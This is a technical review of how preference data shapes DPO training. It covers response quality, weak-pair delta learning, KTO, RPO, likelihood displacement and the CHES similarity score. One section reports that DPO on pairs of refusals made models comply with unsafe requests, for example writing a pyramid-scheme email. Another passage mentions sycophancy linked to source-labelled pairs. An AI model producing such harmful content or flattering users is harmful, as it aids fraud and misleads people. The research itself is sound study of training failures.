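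The researchers tested how much the preferred response matters using Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected responses at five quality levels, as ranked by a reward model. The table shows the results of fixing one response in each pair and changing the other. Each score is an average of three runs.

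| Winner | Loser | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7 | 76.8 | 74.3 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 | 76.7 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 | 76.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 75.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 76.5 |

Changing the winner moved the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while changing the loser moved it by 2.9. A better winner also widens the gap between the responses, so the researchers ran a second test to separate the two effects. Better winners added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gaps were nearly equal, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the winners were identical.

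This is good evidence that the winner matters more than the size of the gap for chat, but weaker evidence about quality in general. In the table, the choice of winner changed the scores on mathematics and on checkable instructions by only about a point. A reward model ranked the responses and a judge model compared the final answers, so a bias toward some style shared by both models would look like an effect of quality. The results don't conflict with those from DCRM, because the researchers varied the gap in reward rather than the similarity of the texts.

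The policy's own samples also helped more when the winners were good. When these samples made up a tenth of the data, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good winners and from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones.

### Which response should lose?

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that sampling more responses per prompt to get a better winner eventually lowers the trained model's score when the worst response is used as the loser. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 45.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with five samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

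To find out why, they drew 200 responses to each prompt and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the reward scores (σ here is not the logistic function). They then picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They built one dataset for each of the 21 possible pairs and trained four models on each dataset. The table shows the length-controlled scores when the highest-scoring response was the winner. The "base" models had only supervised fine-tuning, and the "instruct" models came already tuned by their developers.

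| Losing response | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| μ − 2σ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| μ − σ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| μ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| μ + σ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| μ + 2σ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

For all four models, the response at μ − 2σ worked best as the rejected response, though for Llama instruct anything from there to the mean worked almost equally well. Scores fell sharply when the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one. The loss barely fell during training on those pairs, which suggests that the policy could not distinguish the two responses. An extreme chosen response did no comparable harm, since the maximum and the response at μ + 2σ gave similar results.

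Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure of pairing the best response with the worst to overfitting. These pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best policy. They argue that the expected extremes of n samples lie at about μ ± σ√(2 log n), so the gap between them grows with n until the logistic function in the DPO loss is nearly flat and the model learns little from the pair.

That argument has a gap, because DPO's loss depends on the policy's own probabilities and never uses the reward model's scores. Even if it did, the scores for the two prompts whose distributions the paper plots vary far too little to flatten the logistic function, with standard deviations of about 0.004 and 0.010 under the main reward model. A more likely explanation is that the worst of 200 responses often has an unusual defect, such as breaking off or repeating itself. The policy can learn to separate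 such a response from a good one without learning anything about quality, and DPO then gives the pair little weight.

The researchers' practical rule takes the worst of five random samples as the loser and the best of all n as the winner. If the samples' scores are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. That is closer to μ − σ than to the recommended μ − 2σ, but the table suggests that this lowers performance only slightly. The trained models' scores mostly rose as n grew from 5 to 200, with diminishing returns. With 400 samples and a loser at μ − 2σ, Llama instruct reached 49.1%. This was a modest improvement for eighty times as many samples, 3.9 points above the researchers' own five-sample result but only 0.9 above one that SimPO's developers had published for the same model.

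### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

Although good winners matter, a model can learn from pairs worse than its own output, as Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. In a pilot, they removed from UltraFeedback all responses from models that people rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9% on eight tests before training on the remaining data, 56.1% after training to imitate the winners, and 64.5% after DPO on the same winners and their losing partners.

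A simple experiment isolates the effect. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings in each response. Geng and colleagues trained it on responses with fewer sections than that:

- Imitating responses with three sections lowered the average to 4.4.
- DPO with three sections as the winner and two as the loser raised it to 81.1, with almost every word a new heading.
- DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 1.1.
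- DPO on pairs with three sections each left it at 6.1.

The policy had learned to add sections, and it wrote far more of them than any response in the data had. This also limits how well another theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* applies to real networks. Under that theorem, DPO doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. But real networks use the same parameters for many responses, so training on a few can change the probabilities of the rest.

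The DPO formula allows the same kind of improvement in accuracy. Suppose a reference model answers 70% of questions correctly, and the winning responses are correct 60% of the time and the losing ones 40%. With β at 1, DPO multiplies the probability of a correct answer by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and that of a wrong answer by 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, before normalization. The ideal policy is then right 84% of the time, even though the winning responses were less accurate than the reference model. The winners' quality is therefore a ceiling only in the special case where the reference model writes the losers and β is 1.

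In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B SFT using prompts from its developers' preference dataset. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every winning response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every losing one. The original responses came mostly from much larger models, and GPT-4o judged them at a cost of about $10,000. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Model | Average of 11 tests | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
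|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the winners | 57.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 17.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 57.2 | 31.2 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| After DPO on the Qwen pairs | 63.4 | 42.6 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| After DPO on the original pairs | 63.0 | 42.6 | 80.4 | 32.8 |

Qwen followed checkable instructions less reliably than Tülu, so the gain on IFEval is evidence that Tülu learned from responses weaker than its own. The gain in mathematics isn't, because Qwen was far better at mathematics than Tülu. Training on responses from an even weaker pair of models, with Qwen 1.5B's preferred over Qwen 0.5B's, still raised Tülu's average to 59.3%, although Qwen 1.5B itself averaged only 45.8%.

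Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average difference between winner and loser grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Better winners helped until they were about as good as the policy, and made little difference after that. The exceptions were the two pairings in which the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. Training on these made the policy worse and lowered the probabilities of both the winning and losing responses.

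This study and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* started from the same model but disagree about how much the winner's quality matters, most likely because they used different tests. The strong effect of better winners appeared mainly on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues averaged 11 tests, most of which have checkable answers. On tests with checkable answers, both studies found that improving the winner further added little.

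A proof for a much simpler learner shows why two weak teachers can help. The learner is a logistic regression that sorts inputs into two classes, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its parameters and the correct ones. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of that angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The student moves towards the better teacher's labels and away from the worse teacher's. It improves if

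(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × (overlap between the student's errors and the difference in the teachers' errors)

Suppose the cosines are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, which correspond to accuracies of about 80%, 67% and 60%. The left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. If the errors are unrelated and the model has 10,000 parameters, the right side is typically about 0.006, because random directions hardly overlap in so many dimensions. With 100 parameters, the right side would be about 0.062, and the student might not improve. Training must also stop before the student picks up too many of the teachers' errors.

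### Why do source-labelled pairs sometimes fail?

Delta learning improves models using pairs labeled by source, but several other datasets labeled this way didn't help or made models worse. Both results follow from the DPO formula, because the ratio π_w/π_l includes every way in which one source differs from the other. The policy becomes more accurate if the better source is more accurate, and it also uses more emojis if that source uses more. Whether it improves overall depends on which differences are larger and more consistent, and on how long it trains.

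One relevant difference is how often the source assumed to be better actually gives the better response. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their Qwen pairs. Its labels matched the rule based on model size in 80.5% of cases, and training on them gave nearly the same average score as training on the rule's labels. The rule that Gemma's response is always better matched the reward model's scores only about 70% of the time.

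The styles of the two models that write the responses probably matter too. Two Qwen models of different sizes are likely to use more similar layout and phrasing than Gemma and Mistral, so more of the difference between their responses is in quality. But pairs from the same family brought no average gain in Curci and colleagues' experiments. The theorem assumes that the teachers' errors are mostly unrelated to the student's, and a consistent bias can violate that assumption, however large the model.

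The starting model also affects how much room there is for improvement. The large gains came from models with no previous preference training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already had this training, gained only 0.4 points when Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller model in the same family. Huang and Goyal likewise used chat models already tuned by their developers.

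A good average can also hide a specific fault. More than a third of the 6.2-point average gain from the Qwen pairs came from AlpacaEval 2, and some of that could be due to style. Most of the 11 tests would not detect the increase in sycophancy that Blank and colleagues link to Olmo 3's source-labelled pairs. No single experiment has varied the writers' family, the quality gap and the starting model together, so the relative importance of these explanations is unknown.

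### Training without matched pairs

Some methods don't compare two responses to the same prompt at all. KTO, the loss that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues applied to single responses, is short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses. For each response, marked good or bad, it computes

g = β log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − z

where z is β times the average divergence of the policy from the reference model. The loss is 1 − σ(g) for a good response and 1 − σ(−g) for a bad one. In DPO, a response has to beat its partner. In KTO, a good response has to become more likely by more than the policy's general drift, and a bad one has to fall below it.

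*Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does the opposite and adds comparisons. Its method, RPO, compares each winning response in a training batch with every losing response in the batch, including those to other prompts. A comparison counts for more if the two prompts are similar in meaning. Its weight is proportional to e^(−d/τ), where d is the distance between the prompts and τ controls how quickly the weight falls. With τ at 0.5 and three losing responses whose prompts are at distances of 0, 0.4 and 0.9, the weights are 62%, 28% and 10%.

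When the two responses answer different prompts, the term Z(x) does not cancel as it does in DPO. Yin and colleagues ignore it, assuming that it is similar for similar prompts and that the weights suppress pairs with dissimilar prompts.

Three models were trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, and GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the winning responses in the test set. The "shuffled" version of RPO separated winners from losers before forming the batches, so a response was seldom in the same batch as its original partner. All figures are win rates in percent.

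| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.7 | 63.3 | 72.3 | 30.8 |
| KTO | 67.8 | 71.5 | 61.1 | 15.1 |
| RPO, shuffled | 61.3 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 31.2 |
| RPO, with original pairs | 68.8 | 72.7 | 78.5 | 38.9 |

KTO scored higher than DPO on both Llama models and much lower on Mistral, so neither method is reliably better here. Nearly all the dialogue scores are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the test used 256 prompts and that the standard error is about three points. Differences of a few points are therefore uncertain.

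Even so, the results suggest that a policy can learn without closely matched pairs. Answers to different questions differ far more than two answers to the same question, yet shuffled RPO performed about as well as DPO or better on two of the three models. Keeping the original pairs still improved every score in the table, and giving more weight to comparisons between similar prompts was essential. When Yin and colleagues weighted all comparisons equally, Mistral's win rate fell to 68.4%, below DPO's. A shared topic, like shared wording, seems to remove differences that would obscure quality.

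Pairing still has some effect when the loss ignores it. If the dataset contains both responses from a closely matched pair, KTO raises the probability of the shared words in one response and lowers it in the other, so much of the irrelevant update cancels over time. This may be why D'Oosterlinck and colleagues still found their rewritten responses useful after splitting the pairs for KTO.

A third approach treats the good and bad responses as samples from two distributions and estimates the ratio between them. An earlier version, direct density ratio optimization, divides a response's probability among bad responses by its probability among good ones. This ratio grows without bound for responses that appear only among the bad ones, which makes training unstable. In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues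 (2026) instead compare the good responses with a mixture of good and bad ones. If good responses make up a share α of the mixture, the ratio cannot exceed 1/α. With α at 0.5, training stops raising the probability of a good response once it reaches twice its probability under the reference model.

They prove, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, that with enough data and a flexible enough model, the policy converges to the distribution of the good responses. The proof doesn't require pairs, but it assumes that the reference model's output is a mixture of the good and bad responses, in the same proportions for every prompt. This assumption is plausible when the responses are sampled from the policy, but much less so when they come from a public dataset by other writers.

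Matching the winners is also a less attractive goal when the winners are weak. In the earlier example, a method that matched them perfectly would lower a model's accuracy from 70% to 60%, while the ideal DPO policy would raise it to 84%. The same method would also stop at the winners' 80% rate of bullet points, while DPO would reach 90% or more. Developers who trust their winners but not their losers have reason to prefer a method that stops at the winners, and those with weak winners and a reliable quality gap have reason to prefer DPO.

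## Can the two responses be too alike?

Yes, when the winning and losing responses are too alike, DPO can make the policy less likely to write either of them and more likely to write something worse. In one safety experiment, training on pairs that mostly contained two refusals more than halved a model's refusal rate on unsafe requests. Similar wording predicts poorly which ordinary pairs cause this. Similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses predicts it better, and separately written responses can have very similar representations.

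### When both probabilities fall

The DPO loss can improve even while both responses become less likely. Probabilities add up to one, so other responses must then become more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) describes this likelihood displacement as benign if those other responses are as good as the winner, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

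The two probabilities tend to move together because the same parameters determine both. Let g_w be the gradient of the winner's log-probability and g_l the gradient of the loser's. A DPO update moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l. According to *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, the log-probabilities then change by approximately

winner: C × (‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

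loser: C × (g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

Here C is a positive number, ‖g‖² is the squared length of a gradient, and g_w·g_l is the inner product of the two gradients, which is large when they are long and point the same way. The paper calls this effect gradient entanglement because each response's change depends on the other's gradient.

Suppose the squared lengths are 100 for the winner and 225 for the loser, and the inner product is 120. The winner's change is proportional to 100 − 120 = −20 and the loser's to 120 − 225 = −105, so both fall, but the margin grows by 85 on the same scale. If the inner product were 60, the winner would rise by 40 and the loser would fall by 165.

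The winner's log-probability therefore falls when the inner product of the two gradients exceeds the squared length of the winner's gradient. This requires the loser's gradient to be longer, which the researchers often found. If the winner's gradient is longer, both log-probabilities can rise instead. In one comparison on pairs of summaries, both rose for Mistral 7B and both fell for Llama 3 8B.

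### Correct words after an edit

When two responses differ only by a small edit, their gradients can be very similar. Pal and colleagues argued in 2024 that this lowers the probability of correct words after the edit, and *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* later worked out the effect at each position.

Suppose that, in the two Apollo 11 answers that differ only in the year, the model gives "Collins" a probability of 0.9 after the text with 1969 and 0.8 after the text with 1968, because its predictions are less confident after the wrong year. Training pushes the probability of "Collins" up in the winner and down in the loser, and the strength of each push is proportional to the gap between that probability and 1. The gap is 0.1 in the winner and 0.2 in the loser, so the downward push is twice as strong. Because the preceding texts are nearly identical, both pushes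 act on much the same parameters, and the model becomes less likely to write the correct name after the correct year.

The drop in log-probability at each word is small but can add up. If the two contexts share all their parameters and "Collins" has only one alternative, the log-probability of "Collins" falls by 0.02, in units of the step size. If 1969 had a probability of 0.7 and 1968 had 0.2, the log-probability of the correct year rises by 1 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. Twenty-five later words like "Collins" would cancel that gain. The argument assumes that the model always assigns a higher probability to the shared ending after the correct text, which is plausible but needn't hold for every edit.

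The researchers tested the idea by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. In one dataset, the two responses were "Positive" and "Negative". In others, the same ending followed both words, either "sentiment" or "sentiment based on my judgement". The winner's log-probability rose for the single-word responses but fell when an ending was added, and it fell further with the longer ending. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in partly opposite directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost the same. However, the measured inner products were not large enough for the formula to predict a fall. The researchers suspect that their approximation was too loose.

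This suggests that shared-prefix pairs have an advantage over rewritten pairs. If two responses share only their opening, there is no shared ending for training to make less likely. A rewritten pair can have one, because a correction in the middle of a long response leaves the text after the correction the same in both versions.

DPO-Positive, the loss that Pal and colleagues proposed, adds a penalty that applies only when the winner has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

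L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] − λ max(0, log [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_θ(y_w | x)]) )

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. In the earlier example, where the winner's log-probability fell by 3 and the loser's by 8, ordinary DPO's loss was only 0.47. With λ at 1, DPO-Positive subtracts 3 from the margin, so its loss is 2.58 and training pushes the winner's log-probability back up. In the summarisation experiments, DPO-Positive and three other losses with an extra term for the winner all raised the winner's log-probability.

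*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* also proposes scaling the two gradients to the same length before subtracting them. To a first approximation, the update then can't lower the winner's probability or raise the loser's. But if the gradients point in almost the same direction, both probabilities barely change, so scaling prevents the harm from a very similar pair without making the pair much more informative.

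### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Shared endings can't be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues found the same problem with one-word responses. They first fine-tuned models to answer with a word such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Never" when asked whether they would say a given statement. They then trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, and repeated this with up to ten different prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the winner's probability between any two steps, averaged over the runs.

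| Model | Winner | Loser | Winner's probability | Words of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

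When the two words were opposites, the probability went mainly to other forms of the preferred word, such as lowercase "yes". When they had similar meanings, some of the probability went to words with a different or opposite meaning.

A model chooses its next word by comparing a stored vector for each word with its current internal state. During DPO on a one-word pair, other words gain most if their vectors point in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the direction is (0.5, −1). Its inner product with "Yes" is 0.5, while its inner product with another word at (−1, 0), such as "Nope", is −0.5. Training on this pair therefore raises the probability of "Yes" relative to "Nope".

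Subtracting one negative word's vector from another's removes most of the negative meaning they share. In Gemma 2B, the difference had a length of only 0.16 along the vector for "No", compared with 3.14 at right angles to it.

Razin and colleagues also prove that a one-word winner can't become less likely if the model's internal state for the prompt stays fixed and only the word vectors change. This counts against an earlier explanation by Ren and Sutherland, who studied that case and argued that pushing down the loser concentrates probability on words that were already likely. This does happen, but when the internal state is fixed, the upward push on the winner outweighs it.

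The one-word results are less alarming than the table suggests, because most of the falls came after a rise. In four of the six settings, the winner was still more likely after 100 steps than before training. The shift to the opposite meaning could also be brief. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by about 0.40 after 5 steps, but forms of "no" had replaced it by step 25. Without the initial fine-tuning, "Yes" still gained in Gemma 2B but not in OLMo 1B. The experiment shows that DPO can push a model towards the opposite answer, but not that the model usually still favours that answer at the end of training.

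### Likeness inside the model

For longer responses, the theory also involves hidden states, the vectors that a model computes at each position before it predicts the next token. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden states over all positions in the winner, and H_l the same sum for the loser. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²

CHES resembles the gradient formula, in which the winner's probability falls if g_w·g_l is greater than ‖g_w‖², but it uses hidden states instead of gradients. A developer can compute these by running the model once over the data, without any training. CHES simplifies the full theory, which multiplies each pair of positions by its own coefficient. It sets all these coefficients to one, on the grounds that about 69% of them are positive.

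To test the score, the researchers used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback, then trained a separate copy of each model on each of five groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. The winners' log-probabilities rose in the lowest-scoring groups, then fell by larger amounts as the scores increased. When the researchers ranked the pairs by edit distance instead, the winners' log-probabilities rose in almost every group, with no clear pattern. Comparing only the final hidden states of the two responses worked no better. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences.

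Edit distance probably failed because UltraFeedback contains few pairs of the kind Pal and colleagues had in mind. Even the closest sixth of the pairs Jiang and colleagues sorted typically differed by far more than one word. Edit distance also ignores meaning. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, this isn't something I'm able to do" share almost no words, but a model may represent them in much the same way.

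Part of CHES's success may come from response length. In Llama 3 8B, over 99% of the inner products between the hidden states of different responses were positive, so each extra token in the loser tends to raise the score. As an extreme case, suppose every hidden state is the same unit vector. A 100-token winner and a 200-token loser then score 100 × 200 − 100² = 10,000, and swapping the lengths gives −20,000. In UltraFeedback, the highest-scoring pairs did tend to have longer losers, and the lowest-scoring pairs tended to have longer winners. The researchers didn't compare CHES with a ranking by length alone, so it's unclear how much it improves on counting tokens.

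For their safety experiment, they used a version that averages over the response's tokens instead of summing. With this version, both pairs in the extreme case above would score zero.

### Two refusals

That experiment used SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and two models that already refused most of them, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct. For each request, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal always beat a non-refusal. When both or neither of the responses were refusals, a reward model picked the winner. They used about 370 requests for training and the rest for testing.

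For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. The only purpose of the training was to make the models refuse, but DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma, with similar drops on the test requests. For example, Llama had refused twice, in slightly different words, to write an email inviting retired women to join a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email.

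The researchers sampled the two responses in each of these pairs separately at a temperature of 1.0, as the LLM-jp-4 developers did. Separate sampling produces distinct responses only if the model's behaviour varies. If a model refuses every request 80% of the time, two independent samples will both be refusals 64% of the time. The share is higher if the model refuses some requests more consistently than others, with the same average. The usual pipeline will therefore produce more pairs of refusals when the model is already safer.

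Choosing winners at random when both responses were of the same type gave similar results, so how the reward model ranked refusals was not the cause. Training only on pairs of refusals also lowered the refusal rate. So did training only on pairs of non-refusals, which is harder to explain, because if DPO makes two harmful answers less likely, one might expect refusals to become more likely. The theory describes when a winner's probability will fall but gives little indication of which long responses will become more likely instead.

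The researchers also used the largest learning rate that still reduced the loss, fifty times the rate in their UltraFeedback test. With batches of 32, one pass through the data took only about a dozen updates. A lower learning rate might do less damage. Razin and colleagues don't claim the problem is universal, and they point out that DPO often improves models in general instruction following.

### Three ways to prevent the loss of refusals

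The researchers tried three remedies. The first added a supervised term to the loss, which trains the policy to imitate the winner as well as to prefer it. The second replaced the sampled pairs with responses from many models, always pairing a refusal with a non-refusal according to human labels. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The table shows the average change in the winner's log-probability and the effect on refusals.

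| Training | Gemma 2B IT | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all sampled pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| The same with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| Responses from varied models | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| The 5% with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |

Filtering raised the refusal rate even though the preferred responses became much less likely. The probability they lost must have gone largely to other refusals, so the displacement was mostly benign. The supervised term made the preferred responses more likely but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. A developer who monitors only the preferred response's log-probability could therefore reject a training run that is working. It's better to also sample responses during training and check what they contain.

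The filtered dataset had only 18 or 19 pairs (5% of about 370), less than one batch, so a single pass would give the model one update instead of a dozen. The researchers didn't compare it with a random 5%, so some of the benefit over the full dataset could come from training less, but that can't by itself explain why refusals rose above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again.

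The varied responses may have worked because each pair contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer, not because many models wrote them. The researchers also trained on these pairs at a fifth of the learning rate. In the sampled data too, pairs with one response of each type tended to have lower CHES scores. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit by discarding pairs whose responses get the same label from the judge. LLM-jp-4's rule that the winner of a safety pair must lead by at least one point probably also removes many pairs of refusals.

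### Causes outside the pair

Likeness between responses in different pairs may matter too. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that one DPO update on a single pair made the winner more likely and the loser less likely. It also made a third response, similar in meaning to the winner, more likely. But when they made one update on many pairs at once, many of the winners became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning among all the responses in the data, since an update for one pair also affects responses to other prompts.

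This is consistent with the one-word experiments, where a single pair was enough to lower the winner's probability. Kim and colleagues measured only the first update, and many of the winners in the one-word experiments also became more probable at first. Razin and colleagues likewise show mathematically that other pairs can lower a winner's probability, most obviously if the same response is the loser for another prompt.

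Some falls in a preferred response's probability are also correct. In Kim and colleagues' theory, DPO raises a response's probability if the response wins more often than the policy's current scores imply, and lowers it if the response wins less often. If a response beats its competitors 60% of the time but the policy's scores imply 70%, training should lower its probability, even though it usually wins.

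Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) focus more on the losing response in *3D-Properties*. They calculate how sensitive the DPO loss is to each response's probability. If the winner has a probability of 0.2 and the loser 0.002, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to the loser's. They argue that as the loser's probability approaches zero, training keeps pushing it down but pushes the winner's up less and less, and that the winner's probability falls too because the two responses often share words and patterns. However, the difference in sensitivity comes from using raw probabilities. The loss is always equally sensitive to the two log-probabilities, so the calculation alone doesn't explain why the winner's probability falls.

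Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small network to choose among ten numbered responses to four prompts. The preferred responses became more likely at first and then less likely, while probability moved to two responses that never appeared in the training pairs. The numbered responses have no words in common, so displacement doesn't require similar wording.

The effect was milder when both responses started with a probability of 0.12, to imitate on-policy data, than when one or both started at 0.02. Yan and colleagues conclude that on-policy pairs are safer. But the pairs in the refusal experiment were fully on-policy and still did great harm, so on-policy data does not always prevent harm. The small network had no equivalent of two responses that mean the same thing.

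### Alike in wording, meaning or representation?

These studies use "similar" in different senses, and few of them varied one kind of likeness while keeping the others fixed.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Kind of likeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 sentiment labels, *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* | Amount of identical text after one changed word | Wording |
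| One-word answers, Razin and colleagues | Whether the two words agreed or conflicted | Meaning |
| UltraFeedback groups, Razin and colleagues | Which existing pairs to train on | Wording or internal representation |
| Filtered refusals, Razin and colleagues | Which sampled pairs to keep | Internal representation |
| One pair or many, Kim and colleagues | Number of pairs in an update | None within a pair |
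| Numbered responses, Yan and colleagues | Starting probabilities | None |

The GPT-2 and one-word experiments are the best controlled, because the researchers wrote the responses themselves and knew exactly what differed, but they are also the least like ordinary training data. For the UltraFeedback groups, the researchers selected pairs instead of editing them, so a group with high CHES scores also differed from the others in length and probably in other ways.

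Two responses can be too alike in meaning or in wording, and the risks are different. If both are refusals in different words, the policy may learn almost nothing useful from the pair, because either response would be acceptable. A developer can discard such a pair. If one response only corrects a wrong date in the other, the two share nearly all their words, but the difference is exactly what the developer wants to teach. The risk is that the loss also lowers the probability of the correct text around the date, so it makes more sense to keep the pair and change the loss, for example by using DPO-Positive or giving more weight to the changed words.

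This distinction also removes much of the apparent conflict with Huang and Goyal's DCRM, which favours close pairs. DCRM also requires a quality gap, so two equally good refusals score near zero however similar their wording. The pairs it selected from two models' responses were still hundreds of tokens apart, so its success doesn't show that ordinary DPO works well on one-word corrections. DPO's weak result on D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' rewritten pairs is a reason to doubt that it does. They did much better with a loss that separately raises the probability of the winning response.
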